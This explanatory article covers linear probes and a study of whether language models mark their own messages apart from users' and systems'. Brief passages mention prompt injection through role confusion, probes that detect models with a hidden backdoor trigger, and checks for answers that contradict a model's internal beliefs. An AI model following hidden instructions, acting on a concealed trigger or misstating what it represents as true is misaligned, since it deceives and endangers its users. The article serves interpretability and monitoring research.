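# Linear probes for self, user and other agents in the activations of language models

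## What a linear probe is, and what self, user and other agent mean here

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to find out what information they carry. Researchers don't change the network while training the probe. If a weighted sum of the activations is enough to distinguish past-tense sentences from present-tense ones, then the network represents tense in a form that is easy to read.

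Large language models are the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers want to know whether linear probes can also identify the parties to a conversation in these models' activations. The parties are the assistant whose replies the model produces, the user it answers, and anyone else in the text, such as another AI system or a character in a story. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* that a model that fails to distinguish the sources of its text can follow an instruction hidden in a document as if its user had given it. Researchers also want to detect when a model's answer to its user contradicts what the model represents as true, and to monitor systems in which several AI agents write into one another's contexts.

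### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens, which can be words, punctuation marks, or fragments with no meaning of their own. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces the pieces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The model turns each number into a vector, a long list of numbers whose values it learned in training, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. It then produces a probability for every possible next token. The surrounding program picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

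Each layer has two parts. Attention carries information between token positions, so that the vector for "bat" can lose its animal features if "baseball" appeared earlier in the text. A small feed-forward network, usually called an MLP, then works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it, and the running total at a given position is the residual stream. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of such models, the stream after layer ℓ is

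h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output of layer ℓ + MLP output of layer ℓ.

After twenty layers, the residual stream at a position is the token's original vector plus the outputs of twenty attention blocks and twenty MLPs at that position.

Before the first layer runs, the vector for "yes" is the same whoever wrote it (some models also mix in its position), so any information about the speaker has to arrive by attention from elsewhere in the text. The depth at which a probe starts to succeed is therefore a real finding about the model. A drawback for probes is that layers add to the stream and rarely erase from it, so it can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

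### The chat template and its roles

A conversation reaches the model as a single stream of tokens. The chat template, a fixed markup, divides this stream by wrapping each message in special tokens that name its role. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, list five roles in current use. The system role holds standing instructions, normally from the developer. The user role holds the person's messages, the assistant role holds the model's replies, and the reasoning role holds what some models write to work out an answer before giving it. The tool role holds material that the program fetched from outside, such as a web page. System messages have more authority than user messages, and the model should use what a tool returns without following any instructions it contains.

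The model receives the assistant's earlier replies as tokens under a label, like everything else in its context. The program that runs the model assembles this context, so it can put text under the assistant's label that the model never generated. Li and colleagues do this in their experiments. They argue that the context is a deployed model's only record of what it wrote, so the model has to rely on the label to identify the source. But "the model's own text" can mean either text under the assistant's label or text that the model generated, and a probe for one is not necessarily a probe for the other.

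### Source, subject and holder

In this research, "self" means the assistant whose replies the model produces. Li and colleagues set subjective experience aside because there is no accepted outside test for it. They define a functional self as the ability, which outsiders can test, to tell what belongs to one's own role in the conversation from what others supplied. The "user" is the party whose messages carry the user label. "Other agent" means any agent in the context besides these two, such as a second AI system, another author or a fictional character.

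Even with these definitions, a probe "for the self" could be for at least three different things. Suppose a user writes, "The other chatbot I use told me, 'That assistant guesses when it ought to ask.' Does it have a point?" The assistant replies, "Sometimes. I guess at dates."

The source of a text is whoever wrote it, and its subject is whoever it is about. The holder is the agent whose trait, belief or emotion the model represents. In the user's message, each role belongs to a different agent. The user is the source, the assistant is the subject, and the other chatbot, which has a low opinion of the assistant, is the holder.

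| Text | Source | Subject | Holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's message as a whole | The user | The assistant | The other chatbot, of the low opinion; the user, of the doubt about it |
| The sentence inside the quotation marks | The other chatbot composed it; the template labels it as the user's | The assistant | The other chatbot, of the opinion; the assistant, of the habit of guessing |
| The reply | The assistant | The assistant | The assistant, of both the habit and the opinion |

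In the reply, source, subject and holder are all the same, as they normally are in a transcript. This makes ordinary transcripts poor test material, because a probe that separates the assistant's replies from the user's messages might be tracking who wrote them, whom they describe or whose state of mind they express. Researchers have to design tests that separate the three. To test source, both Li and colleagues and Ye and colleagues hold a text fixed and change only its label. Comparing prompts about the model with prompts about someone else tests subject, while a probe for what a character believes, or how angry a speaker is, tests holder. Success on one test doesn't establish anything about the other two. For example, a model could mark its own messages without error and have no stable representation of any fact about itself.

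### The probe, worked by hand

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave the method its name and its usual form. They worked on networks that classify images, attached a separate linear classifier to each layer, and compared the classifiers to thermometers placed at many points in a machine: they take readings and never influence the thing they measure. For a vector h from one layer, the probe computes

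p = softmax(Wh + b).

W is a matrix of weights with one row per class, and b has one number per class. The dot product of a class's row with h, plus that class's number in b, is the class's raw score, or logit. Softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, giving probabilities that sum to one.

A real residual stream has thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show the working. Let the classes be self, user and other, with the rows (1, 0) for self, (−1, 1) for user and (0, −1) for other, and let b be zero. For a message whose vector is h = (2, 1), the logits are

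- self: 1 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 2
- user: −1 × 2 + 1 × 1 = −1
- other: 0 × 2 − 1 × 1 = −1

The exponentials are about 7.39, 0.37 and 0.37, which add up to 8.12. Dividing each by that sum gives probabilities of about 0.91 for self and 0.05 each for user and other. A message at (−1, 2) would get logits of −1, 3 and −2, and so a probability of about 0.98 for user.

Training chooses W and b so that the correct labels get high probabilities. The usual penalty for one example is minus the logarithm of the probability the probe gave the correct class. In the toy case, that is about 0.09 if the message was the assistant's and 3.09 if it was the user's. Alain and Bengio note that the problem is convex, so an optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. For a graded label, such as the intensity of an emotion, researchers leave out the softmax and fit the number directly, which makes the probe a linear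 regression.

Fitting one probe per layer shows how the probe's accuracy changes with depth. In ResNet-50, an image network, Alain and Bengio saw the probes' error on new images fall almost continuously, from 94 percent after the first block of layers to 31 percent after the last. A later layer can't contain information about the image that an earlier one lacked, so they attribute the drop to deeper layers arranging the information in a form that a linear probe can use more easily. Similarly, in a conversation, the template's role labels are part of the input, so information about who wrote a message is always somewhere in the model. A probe tests whether that information has reached a particular position at a particular layer in a form that one weighted sum can use.

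Probes are kept linear because a flexible enough classifier, trained on enough data, can work out almost anything from activations that preserve the input, and its success would then reflect its own computation. Linear probes rely on what Barez and colleagues call the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, so that the projection of h on that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. In their survey, they count the success of linear probes and of steering as evidence for a weak version of the hypothesis, but they also list many concepts that do not fit it and call it a useful approximation. A linear probe can therefore fail even when the information is present in the activations.

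### Why training accuracy proves little

Suppose a researcher labels each of 1,600 messages as self or user and trains a linear probe on their activations from a model whose residual stream has 5,120 dimensions. The probe can fit the training messages perfectly, even if the labels were assigned at random.

A weight vector w separates the two classes if its product with h is +1 for every self message and −1 for every user message. This gives 1,600 linear equations in 5,120 unknowns. If the 1,600 vectors h are linearly independent, a solution exists for every possible pattern of signs. With three classes, one can solve the equations for each row of W separately.

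The general result is Cover's function-counting theorem, which Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks*, restate. Points are in general position when every group of them, up to as many as there are dimensions, is linearly independent. For N such points in M dimensions, the number of two-way labellings that a flat boundary through the origin can separate is

C(N, M) = 2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, M−1)],

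where the terms in the bracket are binomial coefficients. Three points in a plane allow 2 × (1 + 2) = 6 of the 8 possible labellings. In three dimensions they allow all 8. Whenever there are no more points than dimensions the sum comes to 2 to the power N, which is every labelling there is.

A probe can fit random labels perfectly even with more messages than dimensions. Half of all possible labellings are still linearly separable when there are twice as many points as dimensions, which is 10,240 messages in this example. In high dimensions the share drops steeply around that point, so with 9,000 messages a perfect fit to coin-flip labels would still be almost certain. Real activations can be linearly dependent, which lowers the number of separable labellings. Most researchers also penalise large weights, which makes a perfect fit to noise harder to reach, but neither factor guarantees that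 it won't happen. Alain and Bengio warned that a probe with too many features can overfit until its readings are meaningless.

### Held-out data, control tasks, text-only baselines and AUROC

The basic remedy is to fit the probe on some examples and score it on others, called held-out data. A probe fitted to coin-flip labels then does about as well as guessing. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious instructions hidden in text, uses a typical split, with 630 documents to fit its role probes and 70 to check them. It splits by document, so passages from the same document never appear in both sets. A probe can still score well on held-out data by relying on something the two sets share, such as a stock opening phrase that only one class uses.

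A held-out score also needs a baseline. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. One way to judge is to compare it with the probe's score on a control task, a method Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced for probes of grammar in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They worried that a probe could simply memorise. To use an example from *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), a probe could learn that the vector for "walk" goes with the tag "verb" without picking up anything about the word's role in its sentence. So Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag out of 45, kept that tag wherever the word occurred, and trained the same probe to predict it. The probe can succeed only by identifying the word and memorising its tag.

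A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on real parts of speech and 71.2 percent on random tags. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent. Accuracy on the real task barely distinguishes the two, but the network did nearly as well on random tags. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's two scores its selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network. *E02 — Linear Probe*, an online reference page on probing, treats a selectivity above 0.3 as a sign of genuine structure. Even this linear probe, at 0.26, would fall short of that. I would not put much weight on any fixed threshold.

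The control also changed which layer looked better. In ELMo, the language model that Hewitt and Liang probed, probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on the second (97.2 against 96.6) but clearly less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang guess that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and that this inflates its accuracy. Any claim that a distinction is located at the layer with the highest accuracy is open to the same doubt.

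In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) objected that a control task looks nothing like natural language, and that a lookup table with no learned parameters solves nearly all of it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the probes ran on a randomised model, so the control score depends on the representations as well as on the probe. Belinkov adds that control tasks suit properties of words, but their use for properties of sentences is less clear. The speaker is a property of a whole message, so the usual substitute is a looser control that trains the same probe on the same activations with labels that should carry no relevant information. If those labels are freshly random for each message, held-out accuracy has to be at chance, and a higher score points to a leak between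 the training and held-out data. A consistent but irrelevant label, such as which of two arbitrary names the speaker has, is more informative because it shows how well the probe can learn a regularity of any kind.

Text-only baselines test whether the wording alone gives the answer away. A researcher trains a classifier on the words themselves, using word counts or a separate text model, with no access to the activations. If the classifier reaches 95 percent accuracy and the probe reaches 96, the probe's result is very little evidence about how the model represents speakers. Belinkov lists other comparisons from earlier studies, including always guessing the most common class and probing a network with random weights. A random network can be hard to beat, since Alain and Bengio found that an untrained network's layers cut a probe's error on handwritten digits from 8 percent to 2.

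Ye and colleagues observe that role and style go together almost perfectly in real conversations. User turns contain questions and reasoning text contains analysis of them, so a probe trained on transcripts may learn only style. They therefore took passages of ordinary web text and wrapped each one in all five role labels in turn. Every class then contains the same words, so a classifier that sees only the passage, without its label, can do no better than chance. Studies that probe for whom a sentence is about cannot use this method, because a sentence about the model and a sentence about someone else must differ in at least one word, so they need a text-only baseline.

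After plain accuracy, the most common score in this literature is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Suppose three messages from the assistant get self scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three from the user get 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The assistant's message scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Unlike accuracy, AUROC does not reward a probe for always picking the majority class. But it can mislead because it ignores the cut-off. If every score rises on a new kind of prompt, the AUROC may stay the same while an alarm set at a fixed level goes off all the time.

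### Decodable, used, or a category of its own

A probe that passes all these checks supports the claim that the information can be decoded. Different evidence is needed to show that the model uses the information, or that it stores "self" as a category of its own.

Decoding is enough for some purposes, such as monitoring, where a signal can be useful even if nobody knows whether the model relies on it. Barez and colleagues describe work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on models with a hidden trigger, which behave normally until a certain cue appears in the prompt. The researchers took the difference between a model's average activations when answering yes and when answering no after being asked whether it is doing something dangerous. That direction identified the triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99.

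Whether the model does rely on it is the gap that Belinkov's review puts at the centre. The model and the probe come out of two separate rounds of training, and nothing in the second round looks at what the model does with the information. The main test is steering, which means changing the activations and watching the model's behaviour. To steer towards a property one picks a direction v, often a row of the probe or the difference between two average activations, and replaces h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. To remove the property one subtracts the part of h that lies along the probe's direction w:

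h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w.

In the toy example, removing the self row's direction (1, 0) from (2, 1) leaves (0, 1). The logits become 0, 1 and −1, the probabilities become about 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09, and the probe now predicts the user. This follows from arithmetic and would happen in any network. The evidence comes from whether the edited model changes its answer when asked who wrote the message. A good test also checks that the change is specific. Li and colleagues repeat their edits along random directions, and they ask the edited model questions unrelated to authorship, such as the product of two numbers.

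Steering results can mislead. An edit may fail to change behaviour because the model holds a second copy of the information that the edit did not reach. When behaviour does change, the edit may have moved several features at once, and a direction that works on one set of prompts may do nothing on another. Early results were mixed. In Belinkov's account, Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) used a probe's gradients to adjust a language model's activations and improved its handling of subject and verb agreement, so the model was evidently using the information the probe found. Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed properties such as part of speech and found that how well a probe could decode a property did not predict how much the model's performance fell without it.

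The three-class probe alone cannot support the stronger claim that "self" is a category of its own. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same vector to every row of W doesn't change the probabilities. Adding (−1, 0) to each row of the toy probe gives (0, 0) for self, (−2, 1) for user and (−1, −1) for other. For the message at (2, 1), the logits are now 0, −3 and −3, and the probabilities are unchanged. The same probe can therefore be read as detecting the assistant, or as detecting the user and the others and calling whatever remains "self". This is why Li and colleagues require more than separability before they credit a model with a self-index, their name for a difference in activations that marks a message as the model's own. The activations for a text under the assistant's label must differ from those for the same text under the user and system labels,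 while the user and system activations must be close to each other.

Another possibility is that the model has no separate direction for each fact about each speaker. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, argue that models bind contents to slots. To store the sequence 2, 1, 7, a network would combine a vector for "2" with a vector for "first place", one for "1" with "second place", and one for "7" with "third place", then add up the results. (They call the slots roles, but these are not the roles of a chat template.) If this also holds for conversations, the model would have a single content "calm" that it can bind to an assistant slot or a user slot, rather than a separate representation for "the assistant is calm". A linear probe would work equally well on either scheme, so we can't tell from its success which one the model uses. But if the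 model binds contents to slots, a researcher who knows the vectors for the slots and the contents should be able to construct a working probe for the user's calm without training one. Zhang and McCoy did this for grammar, on sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", and their constructed probes performed comparably to trained ones.

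## The same message as the model's own, the user's or the system's

In their preprint of October 2026, Li and colleagues put the same short text in an assistant, user or system message and compared the model's activations and answers. The texts are neutral descriptions, such as the entries on a ledger page. They contain no "I" or "you", no role names and no instructions, so they are never about the assistant, and they don't describe anyone's traits or beliefs. The main experiments therefore test source, not subject or holder. Because the model generated none of the texts, "source" here means only the message's role label.

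The paper takes its two levels of "self" from biology. The lower level is tagging the signals one produces, which nearly all animals do. A singing cricket, for instance, suppresses its auditory response to its own chirps. The higher level is recognising oneself in a mirror, which few species do. In a language model, the lower level would be the self-index. Li and colleagues call the higher level self-reference and test it by asking the model who wrote a message. They intend the comparison with animals to be only structural.

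### Twenty-five models and 150 texts

The 150 texts are 49 to 65 tokens long and cover 15 kinds of content, including numeric records, causation and negation. Each kind has two families of five texts, and the texts within a family differ only in their numbers. One family of each kind is used for fitting. The other 15 families (75 texts) are held out and share no wording with the fitting texts.

The 25 models are open-weight, so anyone can download their weights and read their activations. They come from 14 developers and range from 7 billion to 320 billion parameters. Models from Chinese developers received the texts in Chinese and the rest in English, so language and developer vary together.

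In the main design, the text under test opens the conversation. A user message follows, with either a question or the neutral request "Please respond based on the above." The text, the user message and the opening of the reply match token by token in all three versions. Only the header before the text differs, which consists of the role word and any extra formatting that the template gives to assistant messages.

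### A distance comparison instead of a trained classifier

Li and colleagues describe the residual stream over the text as a sum of three parts:

h(role) ≈ c + u × [role is assistant] + ε(role).

Here c is the content, which is the same under every label. The bracket equals 1 under the assistant's label and 0 otherwise, so the own-role offset u appears only when the message is the model's own. The remainder ε is everything else that changes with the label. The claim is that ε is small compared with u. Without that condition, any three vectors would fit the equation. With it, the user and system versions of a text would lie close together, and the assistant version would lie much farther from both.

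The main measure checks this with distances alone. Let D be the distance between the activations for the same text under two labels. The ratio for the assistant is

R(assistant) = D(user, system) / average of D(assistant, user) and D(assistant, system).

If the user and system versions are 1 unit apart and the assistant version is 4 units from each, the assistant's ratio is 0.25, and the user and system ratios, defined in the same way, are both 4 / 2.5 = 1.6. If all three versions are equally far apart, every ratio is 1. A three-class probe could score perfectly on either arrangement, so its score would not distinguish them.

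In Qwen3.8-27B, a 64-layer model from Alibaba, the input embeddings of the words "assistant", "user" and "system" are almost equally far apart. The distance between "user" and "system" is 0.98 times their distance from "assistant". After the first layer, the same ratio, measured on the text of a message presented under each role, is 0.26, so the assistant version is nearly four times as far from the other two as they are from each other.

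A layer carries the self-index if the assistant's ratio is the smallest of the three in at least 80 percent of the held-out texts. The smallest ratio always belongs to the role left out of the closest pair, so the assistant's is smallest when user and system are the closest pair. The gap must be consistent across texts but can be small. Li and colleagues apply this criterion both to the text itself and to the last token of the prompt, where the reply begins. They count a model as having a self-index if any layer beyond the first third of its depth passes at either place. Qwen3.8-27B passes at all 64 layers at both places.

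Li and colleagues also compute a statistic similar to a linear probe. They average the assistant version's offset from the mean of the other two versions over the fitting texts, then compare the resulting direction with the offset for each held-out text. In Qwen3.8-27B, the mean cosine between them stays above 0.76 at every layer, where 1 would mean identical directions. The offset therefore has largely the same direction whether a text describes a ledger or an ordering of events, which rules out a mark built separately for each wording.

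### Predictions, and persistence along the message

The second measure compares the model's predictions, because a gap in the activations might not affect its output. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how much two such sets of probabilities differ, and is zero when they are identical. Li and colleagues compute the divergence between the assistant version and each of the others, then divide it by the divergence between the user and system versions. The model makes these predictions as it processes the text, so there is no need to ask it a question.

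This measure depends on the first. For a small difference δ between two final-layer states, the divergence is about ½ δᵀFδ, where the matrix F describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to each direction, so doubling the distance quadruples the divergence. If the output probabilities are as sensitive to the direction of the mark as to any other, the ratio of divergences should be about 1/R², or 16 when R is 0.25. Across the 25 models, the predicted and measured values have a rank correlation of 0.94. The second measure therefore shows that the mark affects the output probabilities, but a high score mostly reflects the geometry of the last layer.

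The third measure asks how much of the difference survives to the end of the message. The label comes before the text, and the effect of an earlier word might fade as the model reads on. Li and colleagues average the difference between two versions over the first third of the text and over the last third. They keep only the part that different wording families have in common, which they estimate as the mean inner product C between difference vectors from different families. The share kept is

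√(C in the last third / C in the first third).

If C falls from 4 to 1, half of the common difference has survived. They take this at six depths and report the median.

For both measures, they also need to know the effect of any small change before a text. To measure this, they put the text in a user message twice, after introductions that differ by one word, such as "The following is the hospital's record:" and "The following is the school's record:". The 32 pairs cover places, times, names, feelings and other ordinary words.

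### Thirteen models with the mark, seven that recognise their messages

For self-reference, the user message contains the question "Who wrote the message before this question?" The lettered options are the assistant ("you"), the user and the system, and their order varies so that no letter always means "you". Without written reasoning, the score is the probability of the letter for "you". With reasoning, it is the share of answers that are "you". A model counts as recognising its own messages if the score is at least 0.10 higher for them than for both user and system messages.

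Qwen3.8-27B gives "you" a probability of 0.77 for its own messages and at most 0.07 for the others. When it first writes out its reasoning, it outputs "you" for 96 percent of its own messages and none of the others. A version of the paper limited to this model adds that it attributes texts with a larger self-index to itself more strongly, with a rank correlation of up to 0.68.

Of the 25 models, 13 carry the self-index, and seven of those 13 recognise their own messages. None of the other 12 models do. If the two properties were unrelated, the chance that all seven recognising models would be among the 13 would be C(13, 7) / C(25, 7) = 1,716 / 480,700, or about 0.004. This calculation treats the models as independent, although two of the seven are Qwen3.8 models and two belong to OpenAI's gpt-oss family.

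| Model and mode | Layers with the index, on the text | Layers with the index, where the reply begins | "You" for own messages | "You" for user or system messages, whichever is higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 64 of 64 | 64 of 64 | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| gpt-oss-120b, reasoning | 25 of 36 | 33 of 36 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B, reasoning | 64 of 64 | 64 of 64 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
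| GLM-4.6V-Flash, no reasoning | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Moonlight-16B-A3B, no reasoning | 0 of 27 | 0 of 27 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, no reasoning | 6 of 64 | 1 of 64 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

GLM-4.6V-Flash is the clearest example of information in the activations going unused. The index is present at every layer, but without reasoning the model claims messages as its own about equally often, regardless of whose they are. EXAONE-4.0.1-32B also has the index at every layer. It is classed, generously, as a model that recognises its own messages, although it answers that more than four in five of them are not its own.

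The rule that no model recognises its messages without the index is also less firm than the count suggests. Moonlight has no layer with the index, but it gives "you" a higher probability for its own version than for the others in 136 of the 150 texts. Li and colleagues report that the pattern holds for any cutoff of at least 0.08, and Moonlight's average margin is just below that, at about 0.07. A model can evidently pick up a little about the source without meeting their test for the index.

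The templates may account for some of the 12 models without an index. Anything peculiar to system messages pushes the system version away from the other two, which can make the assistant and user versions the closest pair. In four of the 12 (MiMo-7B-RL, MiMo-VL-7B, Moonlight and Apertus), the template inserts a default system message whenever a conversation lacks one. The assistant and user versions therefore both start with that default, while the system version replaces it with the text under test. All four models have zero layers with the index. The shared opening could produce that result even in a model that marks its own messages.

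Conversations also rarely open with an assistant message, so Li and colleagues tested 17 models in a more natural order, where a user first asks for a short description, the text follows, and the question comes last. Five models recognised their messages, eight had only the index, and four did neither. As in the main design, no model recognised its messages without having the index, but some individual results changed. Gemma-4-31B had no index at any layer in the main design, but here it had one at 40 of its 60 layers at the point where the reply begins.

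### Replacing eight directions

To test whether the models use the mark, Li and colleagues edited it in six of the seven models that recognise their messages, all except Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. They edited Qwen3.8-27B both with and without reasoning, giving seven configurations. At each layer, they collected the differences between the assistant and user versions of the fitting texts. They then used singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for most of these differences, and kept the first eight.

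The edit replaces a state's coordinates along those eight directions with the coordinates from another run:

x ← x + (yB − xB)Bᵀ.

Here x is the state to be edited, y is the state at the same place in a run with the other label, and the columns of B are the eight directions. The edit changes x only along these directions. For example, if x is (2, 5, 1), y is (−1, 4, 1) and B holds only the first axis, the edited state is (−1, 5, 1). Removal gives the model's own message the coordinates of a user message, and installation does the reverse. The edits apply at every layer to the text, the template tokens that close it and the question that follows, but not to the role header or the opening of the reply.

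In Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning, "you" has a probability of 0.80 for the model's own held-out texts and 0.04 for the user's. Removal closes the whole gap, making "you" as unlikely for the model's own message as for the user's. Installation closes 65 percent of the gap, raising the probability for the user's message to a little over 0.5. The same edit along eight random directions closes at most 2 percent. Across all seven configurations, removal lowers the rate of "you" to 0.07 or less. The effect of installation varies much more, closing 52 percent of the gap in gpt-oss-120b and 9 percent in Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3-Flash.

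The edited models can still read and calculate. In every condition, they answer at least 93 percent of items correctly when asked for the last number in the message or the product of two numbers. When Li and colleagues confine the edits to a few neighbouring layers, edits before the last third of the network produce most of the effect, though the index is also present in the last third.

Random directions are a weak control, however. A residual stream has thousands of dimensions, so eight random directions capture almost none of the difference between two versions of a text, while the fitted eight are chosen to capture as much of it as possible. The control rules out that any edit of this size would disturb the answer, but it doesn't establish what the eight fitted directions represent. Removing the fitted directions reduces the next-token divergence between the model's own message and the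 user's by 74 to 94 percent. They therefore hold most of what an assistant label changes about the model's predictions, and authorship may be only one part of that.

Larger edits are also less specific. With 64 directions per layer, even a random edit closes 35 percent of the gap on removal in Qwen3.8-27B and 68 percent in MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B.

### A number game that never asks who wrote the message

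The secret game tests whether the edits affect more than the model's answer to a question about authorship. One player, the setter, thinks of a number, and the other guesses it. After the user's opening, a message assigns the roles, for example with "I'm the setter for this game," and gives the number of attempts the guesser has. This message is labeled as either the assistant's or the user's. The user then says it is the model's turn. The model should reply "Go ahead" if it is the setter and with a number if it is the guesser.

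The game still tests source, but it also involves subject because the announcement contains the word "I". To play correctly, the model has to work out whom "I" refers to from the label alone.

Li and colleagues used two system prompts, the second of which adds a sentence telling the model to answer directly if the user asks something that isn't a move in the game. Before running the edits, they tested each configuration in eight games under each prompt. They excluded combinations of configuration and prompt in which the model failed to tell the two cases apart or to answer a control question. Nine of the 14 combinations passed. MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B and EXAONE-4.0.1-32B failed under both prompts because they acted as the setter in nearly every game, whoever had made the announcement. Both are among the seven models that officially recognise their own messages.

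In the check, every remaining configuration acted as the setter in all games where the announcement was its own and in none where it was the user's. The table shows how much each edit changed the share of games in which the model acted as the setter. Each cell covers 100 games, or 50 for GLM-5.3-Flash.

| Configuration | First prompt: removal | First prompt: installation | Second prompt: removal | Second prompt: installation |
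|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 0.00 | +0.05 | 0.00 | +0.25 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning | −0.41 | 0.00 | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −0.53 | +0.56 | −0.36 | +0.72 |
| gpt-oss-120b | excluded | excluded | −1.00 | +0.20 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | −0.08 | +0.52 | 0.00 | +0.66 |

Removal should lower the share and installation should raise it. No edit had the opposite effect, and random directions changed the share by at most 0.02. In gpt-oss-20b, both edits had large effects under both prompts, and in gpt-oss-120b, removal reversed the model's role in every game. The eight directions affect more than the answer to one question in these models.

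The evidence is weaker for Qwen3.8-27B. Without reasoning, removal eliminates the model's claim to have written a message but never changes its role in the game. With reasoning, removal has a sizeable effect under the first prompt, but adding one sentence about questions outside the game nearly eliminates that effect. The role header stays unedited, so the model may still identify the source from there, or from a part of the activations that the eight directions miss. Five of the 18 effects in the table are exactly zero. The paper's summary, that at least one edit works as predicted in each combination, is accurate but makes the results look stronger than they are.

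The label also affects how models treat errors. In the version of the paper limited to Qwen3.8-27B, Li and colleagues gave the model two-step arithmetic problems with the first step already done, sometimes wrongly. The model carried a wrong step through to its answer more often when the step was labeled as the assistant's than when the same words were labeled as the user's (0.92 against 0.75).

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, found a related pattern in nine other models. They planted a wrong claim in a model's own reasoning and told the model to audit it. In other conditions they also repeated the claim byte for byte, labelled as a user message, a tool result or a note in the system's memory. In 10 of 12 settings, at least one of these labels significantly raised the rate at which models explicitly rejected the claim, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Part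 of the gain may come from the repetition, since the baseline contains no second copy. Comparing the labels with each other avoids this problem. For Llama-3.3-70B on arithmetic, a plain user message raised the rate by 60 points and the memory note by 87, but a calculator result raised it by only 3. Models often reached the correct answer without mentioning the error, so the labels affected whether they flagged the error more than whether they could find the answer.

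### A self, or a role that the template marks

The models clearly distinguish assistant messages from the rest. Whether this deserves the name "self" depends on what else could produce the same results.

Li and colleagues split the comparison between the model's own message and ordinary words into two steps, to check whether any two roles would differ as much. User and system messages differ from each other more than two texts introduced by different ordinary words do, by median factors of 1.2 to 2.9 in next-token divergence. This margin is no larger in the models that recognise their messages. The further difference between the model's own message and the two outside roles grows across the three groups of models, with rank correlations of 0.68 for next-token divergence and 0.61 for the share kept. In the 12 models without the index, the model's own message typically diverges from an outside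 one less than half as much as user and system messages diverge from each other. All 25 models learned a template that marks the assistant's turns, so training on such a template can't alone be what sets the message apart.

The divergence result is partly circular. The groups depend on the distance ratios, and the divergences follow them closely, so a correlation between group and divergence was to be expected. The share kept along the message is better evidence because its definition does not depend on which pair of roles is closest.

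The template's extra formatting is a more serious problem. In all seven models that recognise their messages, the template inserts something before an assistant message that user and system messages lack. In Qwen3.8-27B it is an empty reasoning block, which Li and colleagues also tried leaving out, using an option in the template. Without reasoning, the index then remained at only 9 of the 64 layers on the text, all in the first fifth of the network, and at none where the reply begins. The probability of "you" for the model's own messages fell from 0.79 to 0.10. By the paper's criterion, which applies only to layers beyond the first third, Qwen3.8-27B would no longer have a self-index in this mode.

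This also weakens an inference about training. Li and colleagues point out that Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.5-27B share the architecture of Qwen3.8-27B but lack the index. They conjecture that the index forms when training rewards a model for keeping its own records apart from outside material, such as when it learns to act as an agent with tools. But the two older models' templates add no reasoning block to assistant messages, and without that block Qwen3.8-27B looks much like them. The paper proposes comparing checkpoints from before and after agent training, and that comparison would have to use the same template for both.

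Other results are evidence against a purely typographical explanation. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3.8-27B without the block keeps the index at 51 layers on the text and still outputs "you" for 63 percent of its own messages. In the gpt-oss models, Li and colleagues stopped all later tokens from attending to the two extra template tokens. The models' claim to their own messages then fell from 0.77 to 0.61 in gpt-oss-20b, but only from 0.97 to 0.94 in gpt-oss-120b. Phi-4 and Granite-4.1-30B have the index although their templates add nothing, but neither recognises its own messages.

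The paper also cites installation as evidence, because the edit makes models claim a user message as their own even though it has none of the extra formatting. This shows that later layers can read the mark from the activations without the formatting tokens. The formatting could still have caused the mark, because the installed coordinates come from a run that included it. Overall, the formatting seems to be the main cue in Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning and a minor one in gpt-oss-120b.

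Even where the formatting matters little, the mark belongs to a position in the conversation. Li and colleagues accept this and call that position the assistant slot. A model with only its context to go by could detect text inserted there only if the words were out of character. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that some recent models sometimes disown assistant messages they did not write. Style could also work in the opposite direction, and Ye and colleagues found that it can outweigh the role labels. The neutral descriptions in this design give style little chance to interfere.

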